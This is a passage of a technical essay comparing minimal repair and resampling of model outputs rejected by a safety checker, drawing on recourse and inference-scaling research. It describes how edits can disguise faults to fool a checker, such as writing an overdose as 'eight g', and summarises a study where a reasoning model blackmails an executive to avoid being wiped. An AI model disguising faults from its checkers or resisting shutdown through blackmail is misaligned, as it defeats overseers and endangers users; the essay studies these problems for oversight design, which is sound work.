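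Freiesleben also explains why the search mostly finds adversarial examples for images and less often for loan applications. There are vastly more possible images than a classifier has seen, and only a few labels for them. The nearest image with a different label is therefore likely to be one that the classifier's training covered poorly. A loan application has a few features with simple relations between them, so the classifier is more reliable across the whole range. A 300-word answer is more like an image, because the number of possible edits is enormous and the checker has only two labels, pass and fail. But as Browne and Swift would point out, a reviewer who sees "8 g" changed to "eight g" will notice the trick immediately, whereas nobody can spot a doctored pixel.

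### Resampling also selects false passes

Resampling draws each new output without searching for a way past the checker, so each is as likely to be wrong as the one before. But the user sees only an output that passed, and some outputs pass despite being wrong.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024, first circulated as "Inference Scaling fLaws") measured how often solutions to short programming tasks that pass a check are correct. The researchers had models write at least 200 solutions to each task in the HumanEval benchmark, checked them with the benchmark's own tests, and used a much larger set of hidden tests to determine which were correct. Generating more solutions raises the chance that one passes, but not the chance that a passing solution is correct. For several weaker models, the share of passing solutions that were correct was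 lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so those models could not have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. They are now old, but the same limit applies to any model with a checker that sometimes passes wrong answers.

The researchers also asked how many draws are worthwhile if a false pass does harm. They gave a correct solution a value of 1, no answer 0, and a false pass a negative value. When a false pass was worth −4, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with no penalty for computation. Later draws are worse because the model solves the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so most late passes come from hard tasks, where false passes are more common.

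Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the HumanEval results for 17 models and found that better models' mistakes are harder to catch. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding that weaker models' passing solutions are less trustworthy, because weaker models produce many more wrong solutions. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and every correct solution passes, then at these rates about 12% of the weak model's passing solutions are wrong (1.35 of the 11.35 that pass per hundred), against 3% of the strong model's (3.1 of 93.1).

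If the overseer draws many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, resampling can also become a search for answers that the checker wrongly scores highly. Iyengar compared this method with asking a language model to judge each answer and picking at random from those it accepts. On competition mathematics (MATH-500), choosing by a strong combined score gave 86% to 93% correct answers, against about 81% for judges. On graduate-level science questions (GPQA), the same score gave about 43%, while a single judge gave 46% to 49%.

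### The break-even point

Both methods produce false passes, so the overseer needs to know which one produces more. For one prompt, let a be the chance that the model's first output passes the checker, and let b be the chance that it passes but is unacceptable. Let g be the chance that a repaired output is a false pass.

With resampling, the user gets a false pass on the first draw with probability b. To get one on the second draw, the first has to fail, which gives (1 − a)b, and so on. The total is

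b + (1 − a)b + (1 − a)²b + … = b/a.

With repair, the overseer sends the first output if it passes and edits it if it doesn't. The chance of a false pass is

b + (1 − a)g.

The two methods treat outputs that pass the first time in the same way, so they differ only in what happens to a rejected one. Resampling eventually replaces it with a fresh passing output, which is unacceptable with probability b/a. Repair turns it into an edited output, which is unacceptable with probability g. So repair has the lower error exactly when

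g < b/a.

The algebra agrees, since b/a − b = (1 − a)b/a, and dividing both sides by 1 − a leaves g against b/a.

| | a | b | g | Error with resampling | Error with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model usually passes | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| The model rarely passes | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 50% | 23% |

The editor in the second row is twice as likely to produce a false pass as the editor in the first, but using it is still better than asking the model again. Asking again helps very little when the model rarely passes and half of its passes are false, but it is better than using even a fairly good editor when the model is usually right.

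Estimating b/a requires auditing outputs that passed unedited, and estimating g requires auditing repaired ones. Published figures often measure something else. For example, the 16.38% figure for program repair is a share of the mistakes in patches, not the probability that a repaired program is a false pass.

The formula depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail in practice. One is that draws are independent. They aren't if the rejected draft stays in the model's context, as it does when a model resets itself, or if the overseer tells the model what was wrong.

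The values a, b and g describe a single prompt, and averaging them over many prompts can give the wrong answer. Suppose nine prompts in ten are easy and the model always gets them right. On the tenth, a is 0.2 and b is 0.1. The averages are then a = 0.92 and b = 0.01, so resampling appears to have an error of about 1% and an editor with g = 0.2 looks like a poor choice. But all of the rejections come from the hard prompts, where half of the passing outputs are false. The true error over all prompts is 5% with resampling and 2.6% with repair.

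Real prompts do differ this much. In Iyengar's data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. Ten tries solved only 61% of the 128 problems, because the model almost never solved 44 of them. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have solved 96%.

The formula also assumes that every repair ends in a pass and that the overseer keeps drawing until something does. With a limit of N draws, the chance of a false pass falls to

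(b/a)(1 − (1 − a)ᴺ),

which is the counterpart of Iyengar's formula for correct answers. In the second row of the table, a limit of five draws lowers the error from 50% to about 20%, below the 23% for repair. But the user then gets no answer 59% of the time and a correct one only 20% of the time, whereas repair gives a correct answer 77% of the time.

Whether the missing answers matter depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a false pass is four times as bad as a correct answer is good, a repaired output in the second row has an expected value of 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 0, the same as blocking. A fresh passing output has an expected value of 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = −1.5, so resampling would be worse than blocking.

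### Faults that the checker missed

A repaired output can be a false pass because the editor disguised the fault or added a new one, or because the output already had another fault before the edit.

By definition, a minimal repair makes no changes just to fix faults the checker misses. Suppose an answer gives the wrong dose, which the checker detects, and omits a warning for people with liver disease, which it doesn't. Adding the warning would make the edit larger without helping the answer pass, so a minimal repair leaves it out unless the smallest edit that corrects the dose happens to include it, for instance by pasting in a standard paragraph that contains the warning. Resampling generates a whole new answer, which has another chance of including the warning.

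This makes the break-even condition harder to meet than it looks. Suppose 20% of a model's answers have a visible fault, 5% have a hidden one, and the two are unrelated. The checker rejects every visible fault and nothing else. Then 5% of the passing answers have a hidden fault, so b/a is 5%. But 5% of the rejected answers also have a hidden fault, and minimal repair preserves it, so g is at least 5% too. Even a flawless editor therefore does no better than resampling, and an editor that ever disguises a fault or makes a mistake does worse.

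If one misunderstanding tends to cause both kinds of fault, repair does worse. Suppose 5% of all answers still have hidden faults, but 15% of the rejected ones do. Then only 2.5% of the passing answers have hidden faults, so resampling has an error of 2.5%, while g is at least 15%.

Strictly minimal repair wins only if hidden faults are rarer in rejected outputs than in passing ones. This can happen when the checker catches a mistake in some outputs but misses the same mistake in others. For example, a model might almost always give 8 g as the limit. In 90% of its answers it states that dose in grams, and the checker rejects them. In 5% it writes only "sixteen tablets", which the checker can't interpret, and in the remaining 5% it gives the right dose. These are the values of a and b in the second row of the table. Half of the answers that pass are therefore overdoses the checker couldn't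 recognise. In a rejected answer the overdose is stated in grams, so one edit can correct it.

Real editors often change more than they need to, as Zhu and colleagues found with code. The extra changes might remove a hidden fault by luck, or they might add one, as in the tracking program.

### Adding a second checker

One precaution is to run a second checker on every repaired output. *T1* (2025) proves, in a simplified model, that picking the best of several sampled outputs gives a correct one more often when the checker is better at rejecting wrong ones. It proposes using a tool as an extra filter. For the paracetamol answer, the tool could be a calculator that multiplies the number of tablets by the milligrams in each.

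A second checker also helps resampling, however, so it can change which method is safer only if it catches a larger share of the false passes from repair than of those from resampling. Take the first row of the table, and suppose that the second checker never rejects an acceptable output. If it catches 90% of the editor's false passes but only half of the model's ordinary ones, repair only becomes as safe as resampling, and 1 in 91 of the outputs that pass both checks is unacceptable under either method.

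A large difference of this kind is possible because a disguise may work only against the checker it was made for. A rule that searches for numerals misses "eight g", but almost any other checker would catch it. A mistake that is plausible to everyone is harder to catch by changing checkers. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of them fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. The judges accepted about half of the wrong answers on average, so if they had erred independently, only about 15% of the answers would have fooled six or more.

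Iyengar also gives the exact condition under which more checking does harm. If a majority vote multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers, passing becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right. On MATH-500, using a vote of nine judgments instead of one raised the acceptance rate of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The rate for wrong answers rose proportionally more, but final accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, the vote cut the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter, and with 64 draws per question it raised accuracy by 4.8 points.

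Retraining the same kind of checker on the same data may not make it independent of the original. König and colleagues tested gamed cases on refitted versions of their models. In the hiring example, the refitted models accepted 66% to 86% of these cases. In the Covid example, they accepted nearly all of them, because every version had learned to rely on symptoms.

The second checker also has to stay out of the editing loop. If the editor sees its rejections and keeps trying, the search now looks for the cheapest output that passes both, and the overseer has one stricter checker instead of two independent ones. (Training a model against a checker raises a similar problem.)

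### Aiming at the fault

The other remedy is to change what the editor is trying to achieve. König and colleagues replace the requirement that the model accept the result with a requirement on the underlying fact:

minimise cost(a), subject to P(improvement | action a) ≥ γ.

If the decision model remains accurate after people have acted, then the chance of acceptance is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t), where t is the score needed for approval. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the chance is at least 90%.

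They need to know what causes what to calculate the probability of improvement, and they concede that such knowledge is rarely available. Their 2021 paper offers a less demanding rule, which permits only changes to causes of the outcome. Under this rule, an applicant may change who drives the car but not whether it is a minivan, because being a minivan predicts risk without causing it. Making the decision model ignore minivans would also block that change, but the model would lose a feature that predicts risk.

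An overseer doesn't need a causal model to apply the same rule to text. The overseer tells the editor what is wrong ("the daily dose is above 4 g") but doesn't show it the checker's score. The editor may only make edits that change how much of the drug a reader would take, so it can't spell out the number or convert it to milligrams. The checker then runs once on the result.

Repair depends on somebody having identified the fault correctly. A keyword rule can point to the figure that triggered it, but a classifier that returns only a score of 0.83 leaves the editor to guess what is wrong. If the diagnosis is wrong, the editor can introduce an error, as in the cardiology system described earlier. Even when the diagnosis is right, an editor that corrects only the fault it was given will leave any others in place.

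König and colleagues would count an applicant's real improvement even where the original decision model failed to recognise it. An overseer of a chatbot can't do the same, because the overseer usually has no better evidence of improvement than the checker. If a repair aimed at the fault still fails the check, the checker may be wrong or the fault may still be there. The overseer can ask a person to review the answer, generate a new one or block it, but sending the text back to the editor until it passes would restart the search for an edit that hides the fault from the checker.

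## Whether a minimal repair lasts

A repaired output often has to pass the checker more than once. An overseer might repair a help page in March and run it through a new version of the checker in June, after a colleague has shortened the page. If the model hasn't finished the text, the result also depends on what the model writes after the edit. A lasting repair therefore has to still pass after the checker changes, after small changes to the output, and after the model continues the text.

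### Why the cheapest change is fragile

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf, 2022) studies what happens when a bank's information about an applicant is slightly wrong or out of date. In one example, an applicant saves the amount the bank asked for, but their working hours drop slightly in the meantime, and the bank's model still predicts that they will default.

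If a* is the smallest action that works for applicant x, then for any ε > 0 there is provably a possible applicant x′ within distance ε of x for whom a* fails.

The theorem has three conditions. The cost must be strictly convex in the size of the change and lowest when nothing changes, so that a larger change always costs more. A person who can make a change must also be able to make any fraction of it. Each feature must equal a function of its causes plus a separate term for everything else that affects it. This last condition holds automatically when the features don't influence one another.

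The proof extends the earlier argument that the smallest change leaves no margin. Suppose the cheapest action is to save £5,000, and that it also works for someone who is identical but starts with £10 less. The applicant could then reach the same point by saving only £4,990, so saving £5,000 wasn't the cheapest action after all. (Absolute distance isn't strictly convex, but this argument only needs a smaller change to cost less.)

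Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then searched for the smallest change in an applicant's features that would make the least demanding action fail. On five datasets, changes between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶ standard deviations were enough. The standard deviation of age in one of these datasets is 13.6 years, so 10⁻² is about seven weeks and 10⁻⁶ is about seven minutes. These are worst cases, found by searching for the most damaging direction, and a change in the opposite direction would usually help the applicant.

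Text changes in discrete steps, so the closest wording that passes may happen to score well above the checker's threshold, but minimising the edit does nothing to ensure that it will.

For linear models, the remedy is simple. Suppose a model approves applicants whose weighted score is at least b, and the features don't affect one another. An action then works for everyone within straight-line distance ε exactly when it brings the applicant's score to

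b + ε‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is again the length of the vector of weights. The bank can keep its usual method for finding recourse and simply raise the threshold it aims for.

A margin isn't always available. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues construct a classifier that approves applicants only in narrow strips, so every applicant has an action that would win approval, but none of those actions is robust. An invoice total that has to match a ledger to the penny also leaves no room for a margin. In the paracetamol example, a margin is possible but would make the answer wrong. Changing 8 g to 3 g would pass a stricter future checker, but the user asked for the limit, which is 4 g.

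### Planning for a different checker

ROAR, a method by Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, plans for a change in the model rather than in the applicant. It chooses the new features x″ by solving

minimise over x″: max over δ in Δ of ℓ(M_δ(x″), 1) + λc(x, x″).

Here Δ is a set of plausible changes to the model, M_δ is the model after change δ, ℓ is the penalty for missing approval, c is the cost to the applicant, and λ is the weight on that cost. The algorithm alternates between finding the model change most damaging to the current recommendation and adjusting the recommendation to withstand it.

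Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on real changes in data. One dataset of German loans had a later version with coding errors corrected. Another covered loans to small businesses in California over more than two decades, and a third covered students at two Portuguese schools. They trained one model on the original data and another on the changed data, then counted how many recommendations made for the first model still worked for the second. These are the results for logistic regression, with cost measured as absolute distance:

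| What changed | Wachter and colleagues' method: cost / still valid | Ustun and colleagues' method: cost / still valid | ROAR: cost / still valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 1.02 / 54% | 0.85 / 53% | 3.13 / 94% |
| Time | 3.57 / 31% | 1.50 / 16% | 3.14 / 98% |
| School | 8.37 / 29% | 5.29 / 43% | 10.88 / 67% |

ROAR's recommendations lasted much longer but usually required larger changes. In the second row, they required slightly smaller ones than Wachter and colleagues' method did, so how long a change lasts depends on its direction as well as its size.

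Planning for future models can also make a recommendation less likely to work on the current one. With a neural network and the corrected loan data, 78% of ROAR's recommendations worked on the original model and 72% on the new one, compared with 100% and 47% for Wachter and colleagues' method. So an overseer who uses ROAR's approach still has to run the current checker on every repair.

### Choosing a margin

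ROAR is built to withstand the worst change in its set, however unlikely. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, 2022) presents PROBE, which instead lets the applicant choose an acceptable risk of failure. PROBE is designed for people who can't follow advice exactly, such as someone who is told to get a $500 raise and gets $499.95.

If these inaccuracies are normally distributed with standard deviation σ in each feature, and f is a linear score with its threshold at zero, the chance of failure is

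1 − Φ(f(x′) / (σ‖w‖)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At the threshold, f(x′) = 0 and the chance is exactly one half. PROBE searches for a cheap change that keeps this chance below the chosen limit.

With a limit of 35%, PROBE and its rivals gave these results for logistic regression on three datasets:

| Dataset | Wachter and colleagues' method: cost / fails | PROBE: cost / fails | ROAR: cost / fails |
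|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.62 / 46% | 1.56 / 34% | 3.56 / 0% |
| Reoffending | 0.22 / 47% | 0.63 / 28% | 2.99 / 0% |
| Financial distress | 0.49 / 45% | 0.60 / 24% | 1.74 / 0% |

For these linear models, PROBE recommends smaller changes than ROAR, but they are much less robust, although Pawelczyk and colleagues describe PROBE as better than earlier robust methods on both counts. PROBE's advantage is clearer for neural networks. In the financial distress data, it found a working recommendation for everyone, while ROAR found one for only 6% of people. Few overseers would accept a repair that fails a quarter of the time, and lowering the permitted risk would make PROBE's recommended changes larger.

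The same formula applies when the threshold moves instead of the output. Suppose a checker passes texts that score above 0.70, and its next version will have a threshold drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.70 and standard deviation s = 0.05. A repair with margin m fails the next version with probability

1 − Φ(m/s).

If each unit of editing raises the score by the same amount, a margin of 0.05 adds 25% to the edit for a text that scores 0.50, which already needs to gain 0.20 to reach today's threshold. The same margin doubles the edit for a text that scores 0.65, which needs to gain only 0.05 to reach the threshold.

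| Margin | Fails the next version | Passes twelve versions in a row | Added edit cost from 0.50 | Added edit cost from 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |
| s | 16% | 13% | 25% | 100% |
| 2s | 2.3% | 76% | 50% | 200% |
| 3s | 0.1% | 98% | 75% | 300% |

The third column assumes that each version's threshold is drawn independently from the same distribution. The first 0.05 of margin lowers the risk for the next version by 34 percentage points, the second by about 14, and the third by about 2. A margin of s may be enough for an answer that a user will read once, but a page that has to pass every month for a year needs 2s or 3s.

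A margin protects only against the changes it was calculated for. If the average threshold rises to 0.80, a repair with a margin of 2s again has a 50% chance of failing. A high score also doesn't show that the text is acceptable, since an editor can raise the score by exploiting flaws in the checker.

### When many people follow the same advice

One reason a threshold may rise is that other applicants get the same advice. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studies decisions with a limited number of places. Suppose a university has 40 places for 100 applicants and tells the 60 it rejects what score the last successful applicant had. If all 60 reach exactly that score, the original 40 still score at least as high, so hardly any places open up. In Jabbari's experiments, too, rejected applicants who aimed for the original threshold put in effort but barely improved their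 chances compared with doing nothing.

Aiming higher helps some rejected applicants but takes more effort. On one set of income data, raising the limit on each person's effort from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the share who got in from 9.6% to 51.4%, while average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. Giving everyone the same target had about the same success rate, with an average effort of 0.61. But the number of places is fixed, so everyone who gets in displaces somebody else.

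A minimal repair may not last if the checker always rejects the most suspicious 5% of outputs, because each output is judged against the others. If an editor moves the rejected outputs just below the cutoff, the next batch will have a lower cutoff, and many of the repaired outputs may fail again. With a fixed standard, repairing one output doesn't make another more likely to fail.

Advice can also stop working because the institution retrains its model on data from people who followed it. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) call a recourse method performatively valid if anyone the original model would accept after following the advice would also be accepted by the best refitted model, whatever mix of old and new data it is fitted to. They prove that this holds if, given a person's new features, knowing which action they took doesn't help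 predict whether they are qualified.

Automatically generated GitHub commits fail this test because they make a person look more skilled without adding skill, just as switching to a minivan makes a driver look careful without changing how they drive. A master's degree passes more easily because studying for it makes a person more skilled. In König and colleagues' experiments, nearest counterfactuals and causal recourse aimed at acceptance often became invalid, whereas recourse aimed at improvement remained valid in a wide range of settings.

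When retraining invalidates advice, an applicant's effort is wasted, but an overseer may welcome the change. A retrained checker that learns "eight g" is still an overdose should reject the disguised answer. It can learn this only if someone labels the repaired answers correctly. If the overseer labels them acceptable just because they passed the old checker, retraining will reinforce the mistake.

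Other research aims to give advice that lasts or to have the institution honour advice it has already given. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) trains a system to recommend changes that stay valid for a chosen period while applicants compete and thresholds move. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) proposes that the institution choose, from the alternative models available to it, one under which its earlier advice still works. Such a model may not exist, especially when the institution has made promises to many people, and its choice doesn't bind anyone else.

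An overseer could similarly test each new checker on past repairs. The test set should include only repairs that a person has confirmed as acceptable, or it will favor checkers that repeat the old checker's false passes.

### When the model continues a repaired text

A repair to a finished document stays in place. If the model is still writing, its later text may ignore or contradict the repair.

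*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied this in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. In one scenario, a model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. Some chains of thought lead to blackmail. In a second scenario, the model may become a whistleblower.

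The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage these actions, for example by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting an alternative. Some were off-policy, written by the researchers, by other models, or by the same model in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

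The effects of off-policy sentences on the final decision clustered near zero. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. The researchers inserted most of the sentences at the five most influential points in each chain of thought, but random positions gave similar results.

They also looked at what changed in the text immediately around each insertion:

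| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect / plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect / plan changed |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% |
| Written by hand | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence without changing its plan. It ignored off-policy sentences at least about twice as often, but even these usually changed its immediate plan. The difference is much larger in the final decisions, which suggests that models often return to their earlier plan. An overseer who reads only the next sentence or two might wrongly conclude that a repair has worked.

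Deleting a sentence can fail in the same way because the model may write the same thing again later. Macar and colleagues measure a sentence's resilience by how many times they have to remove its content before it stops reappearing. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four removals and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Planning statements took more removals and had more influence, so the sentences most worth deleting may also be the most likely to come back.

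The cause of a bad decision may also be spread over many sentences. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as that a professor favors answer B. They chose 40 chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. Repairing the last sentence before the answer would leave most of this influence in place.

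These experiments used a few prompts and models from 2025, and newer models may respond differently to edits. Models also don't always ignore text they didn't write. In Stream Aligner, corrections from a separate model improved the main model's mathematics. The difference may be that a correct step in a calculation is easier to continue from than a sudden moral doubt in the middle of a blackmail plan.

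Still, the nearest passing edit could easily be off-policy, since the repair formula doesn't depend on what the model would have written. If an overseer changes 8 g to 4 g mid-answer, the model may go on to recommend sixteen tablets anyway. Even if the overseer edits a complete answer, the model could revert to the old dose when the user asks how many tablets to take in the morning.

One solution is to have the model generate several replacements at the point of the fault, discard those that fail the check, and keep the one closest to the original. This takes more work than a direct edit and won't work if the model never produces the right dose. In that case, the overseer can edit the finished answer, but should check follow-up answers for the old figure.

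### What repeated edits do to a document

A repair that fails later usually leads to another repair, and each one is a new chance to damage the rest of the text. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this damage with pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then merges them into one file in date order. A perfect editor would recover the original ledger.

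Their benchmark covers 52 professional fields and uses real documents. A separate program for each field compares the contents, so changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg costs nothing but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply. They tested 19 models on ten pairs of edits, or 20 edits in all:

| Model | Content score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe error by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
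| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

Severe errors, defined as losses of at least 10 points in one pair of edits, account for about 80% of all the damage. A document may therefore stay almost unchanged for several rounds and then lose a large part of its content in one, so checking a few early edits reveals little about the later ones. The stronger models tended to corrupt content rather than delete it, and wrong entries are often harder to notice than missing ones.

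The damage slows down with more edits. If GPT-5.4 had kept losing 5.7% of its remaining score with each pair of edits, it would have scored about 56% after 20 edits instead of 71.5%. But its score never levelled off, and after 100 edits it was below 60%. GPT-5.4 also did worse on longer documents, scoring 91.4% after 20 edits on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000.

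These figures probably overstate the damage from minimal repairs. Many of the tasks reorganise a whole document, which Laban and colleagues found significantly harder for models than making local changes. Python code was an exception, as 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and adds that deployed systems can reduce the damage by verifying each edit. Models are also improving quickly, and the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are only 16 months apart.

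In the main experiment, the models had to write out the whole document after every edit, so they could alter any part of it. Giving them tools to edit files didn't help, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. But the models could still rewrite entire files with these tools, and often did. A stricter system would accept only a replacement for the faulty passage and use code to copy everything else.

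Small edits can add up even without a severe error. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) put arguments through 11 rounds of revision. Each edit stayed close in meaning to the previous version, but together the edits made the arguments more generic and moved them away from their original intent. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased medical notes five times in a row. The notes stayed as useful for predicting whether a patient would return to hospital, but became less useful for assigning diagnostic codes, which depend on finer details. A checker that tests only whether the main point is preserved would miss that loss.

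A model's ceasing to make changes doesn't mean much either. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that successive revisions shrink roughly exponentially as a text approaches a form the model prefers, which may not be the form the author prefers. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), GPT-5 mini changed the meaning of essays more than human revisers did, even when told to make minimal edits, and it pushed different essays in the same direction.

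Limiting the size of each edit doesn't prevent this drift. For an ordinary distance such as Levenshtein distance, the most one can guarantee after n edits is

d(x₀, xₙ) ≤ d(x₀, x₁) + d(x₁, x₂) + … + d(xₙ₋₁, xₙ).

Ten repairs that each change 20 words can leave a text differing from the original by 200 words, so the overseer should keep the original and measure every new version against it. When a repaired text fails a later check, returning to the original and correcting all the known faults in one edit may be better than repairing the latest version again.

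## Repair and resampling compared

Repair and resampling can both be described as changing a model's outputs as little as possible, but in different senses. Repair makes a small edit to a single rejected output. Resampling replaces the rejected output without regard to its content, but across many outputs it preserves how often the model gives one passing answer relative to another.

Suppose a model has five possible answers to a question, A to E, in a row where neighbours are one edit apart. It gives them with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05. The checker passes A, B and C and rejects D and E, so an answer passes with probability 0.80. Repair turns D and E into C, the nearest answer that passes. Resampling draws again until A, B or C comes up. Users then see these answers:

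| | A | B | C | D | E | Average movement | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Resampling | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.525 | 0.22 |

Average movement is the mean number of edits between the model's first answer and the one the user gets, counting zero for answers that pass at once. Repair moves D by one edit and E by two, so the average is 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.25. Resampling turns a rejected D into A half the time, B 37.5% of the time and C 12.5% of the time, an average of 2.375 edits. E moves one edit further, so the average for resampling is 0.15 × 2.375 + 0.05 × 3.375 = 0.525.

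The last column is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If p(x) is the chance that the model gives output x, and q(x) is the chance that the user gets it, then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)).

The divergence is zero when users get exactly what the model would have given them, and it grows when they often get outputs the model seldom writes. For any model and any checker, repair causes less movement than resampling but more divergence.

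### Why each change is minimal

No method that delivers only passing outputs can move outputs a shorter distance on average than repair does. Any such method has to move each output at least as far as the nearest passing one, and repair moves every output exactly that far.

Under resampling, a passing output x reaches the user with probability p(x)/a, where a is again the chance that an output passes. This follows from the same sum that gave b/a for false passes. The resulting distribution, p_C, keeps the passing outputs in their original proportions, so A, B and C stay in the ratio 4 to 3 to 1 in the table.

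Now take any other distribution q that contains only passing outputs. On those outputs p(x) = a × p_C(x), and substituting this into the definition gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_C) − ln a.

The term −ln a is the same for every q. The other term is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p_C. So resampling gives the closest possible distribution, with a divergence of −ln a, which is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 in the example. Repair's divergence is the same 0.22 plus another 0.11 because it departs from the model's proportions.

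*Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* (Blanke, Shamekh and colleagues, 2025) proves this result for models that generate physical states, as a special case of Csiszár's 1975 work. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) applies the result to text.

The divergence −ln a is also the logarithm of the average number of draws, 1/a. It is 0.69 when half of the outputs pass and 2.3 when one in ten does. A requirement that the model rarely meets therefore makes resampling slow and the results unlike the model's usual behaviour. For long texts, the divergence per word is still small. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) considers a filter that accepts every text with probability at least ε. Resampling with this filter raises the loss per token, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text,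 by at most −ln(ε)/n for a text of n tokens. With ε at 1% and 300 tokens, the limit is about 0.015.

Kim and colleagues try to make resampling faster when few outputs pass. Their method, GUARD, first trains or prompts the model to pass more often and then resamples from this adjusted model, m. If g is what resampling from the original model would give, and gₘ is what resampling from m gives, they prove that

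KL(g‖m) = KL(g‖gₘ) − ln(pass rate of m).

Neither term on the right can be negative, so an adjusted model close to g is fast and distorts little. An overseer who tells the model what was wrong before asking again uses a rough version of this method. The new answers should pass more often, but Kim and colleagues found signs that prompting loses some of the variety in g.

They also point out that blocking a forbidden word as the model writes gives different results from resampling. Suppose half of a model's answers open politely and never contain the word, while the other half open rudely and contain it 80% of the time. If software blocks the word just as the model is about to write it, half of the answers still open rudely. Resampling every answer that contains the word replaces most of the rude ones, so only one in six of the final answers opens rudely. Blocking the word is a small local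 repair that keeps the opening that usually led to the fault.

### Which measure matters

The user who asks about paracetamol gets one answer and does not care how often the model would have given a different one. Movement is the more natural measure for that user, because a small edit preserves the good advice about spacing the doses.

Divergence matters more to someone responsible for a million answers. An auditor's findings from a sample of answers that passed unedited also apply to resampled answers, because these come from the same distribution, but they don't apply to repaired answers. Divergence also penalises off-policy text, while movement does not. If the model gave the nearest passing answer in the example only once in 10,000 tries, moving a fifth of all answers there would add about 1.5 to the divergence.

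In the table, repair also triples the share of C, the answer closest to the checker's limit, and two-thirds of the Cs that users see were originally D or E. If the checker is slightly too lenient and C is in fact unacceptable, then 30% of the model's original answers were unacceptable (C, D and E), and repair leaves that share unchanged. Resampling lowers it to 12.5%.

But suppose C is fine and A, the model's favorite answer, is a mistake the checker misses. Repair then leaves the share of A at 40%, while resampling raises it to 50%, because resampling multiplies the share of every passing answer by 1/a. Both cases follow the break-even rule: repair is safer when its edited outputs are unacceptable less often than the model's ordinary passing outputs. Movement and divergence don't measure whether answers are acceptable, so a low score on either is not evidence of safety.

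An overseer can also combine the two methods by drawing several new passing answers and keeping the one nearest to the rejected answer. With two new answers, the average movement in the example falls from 0.525 to 0.45, and the divergence rises only from 0.22 to 0.23. With five, the figures are 0.36 and 0.25, and C makes up 20% of what users see instead of 30%. The main drawback is the number of draws, since five passing answers take more than six draws here and would take 50 if only one in ten passed.

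### Correcting a robot's actions

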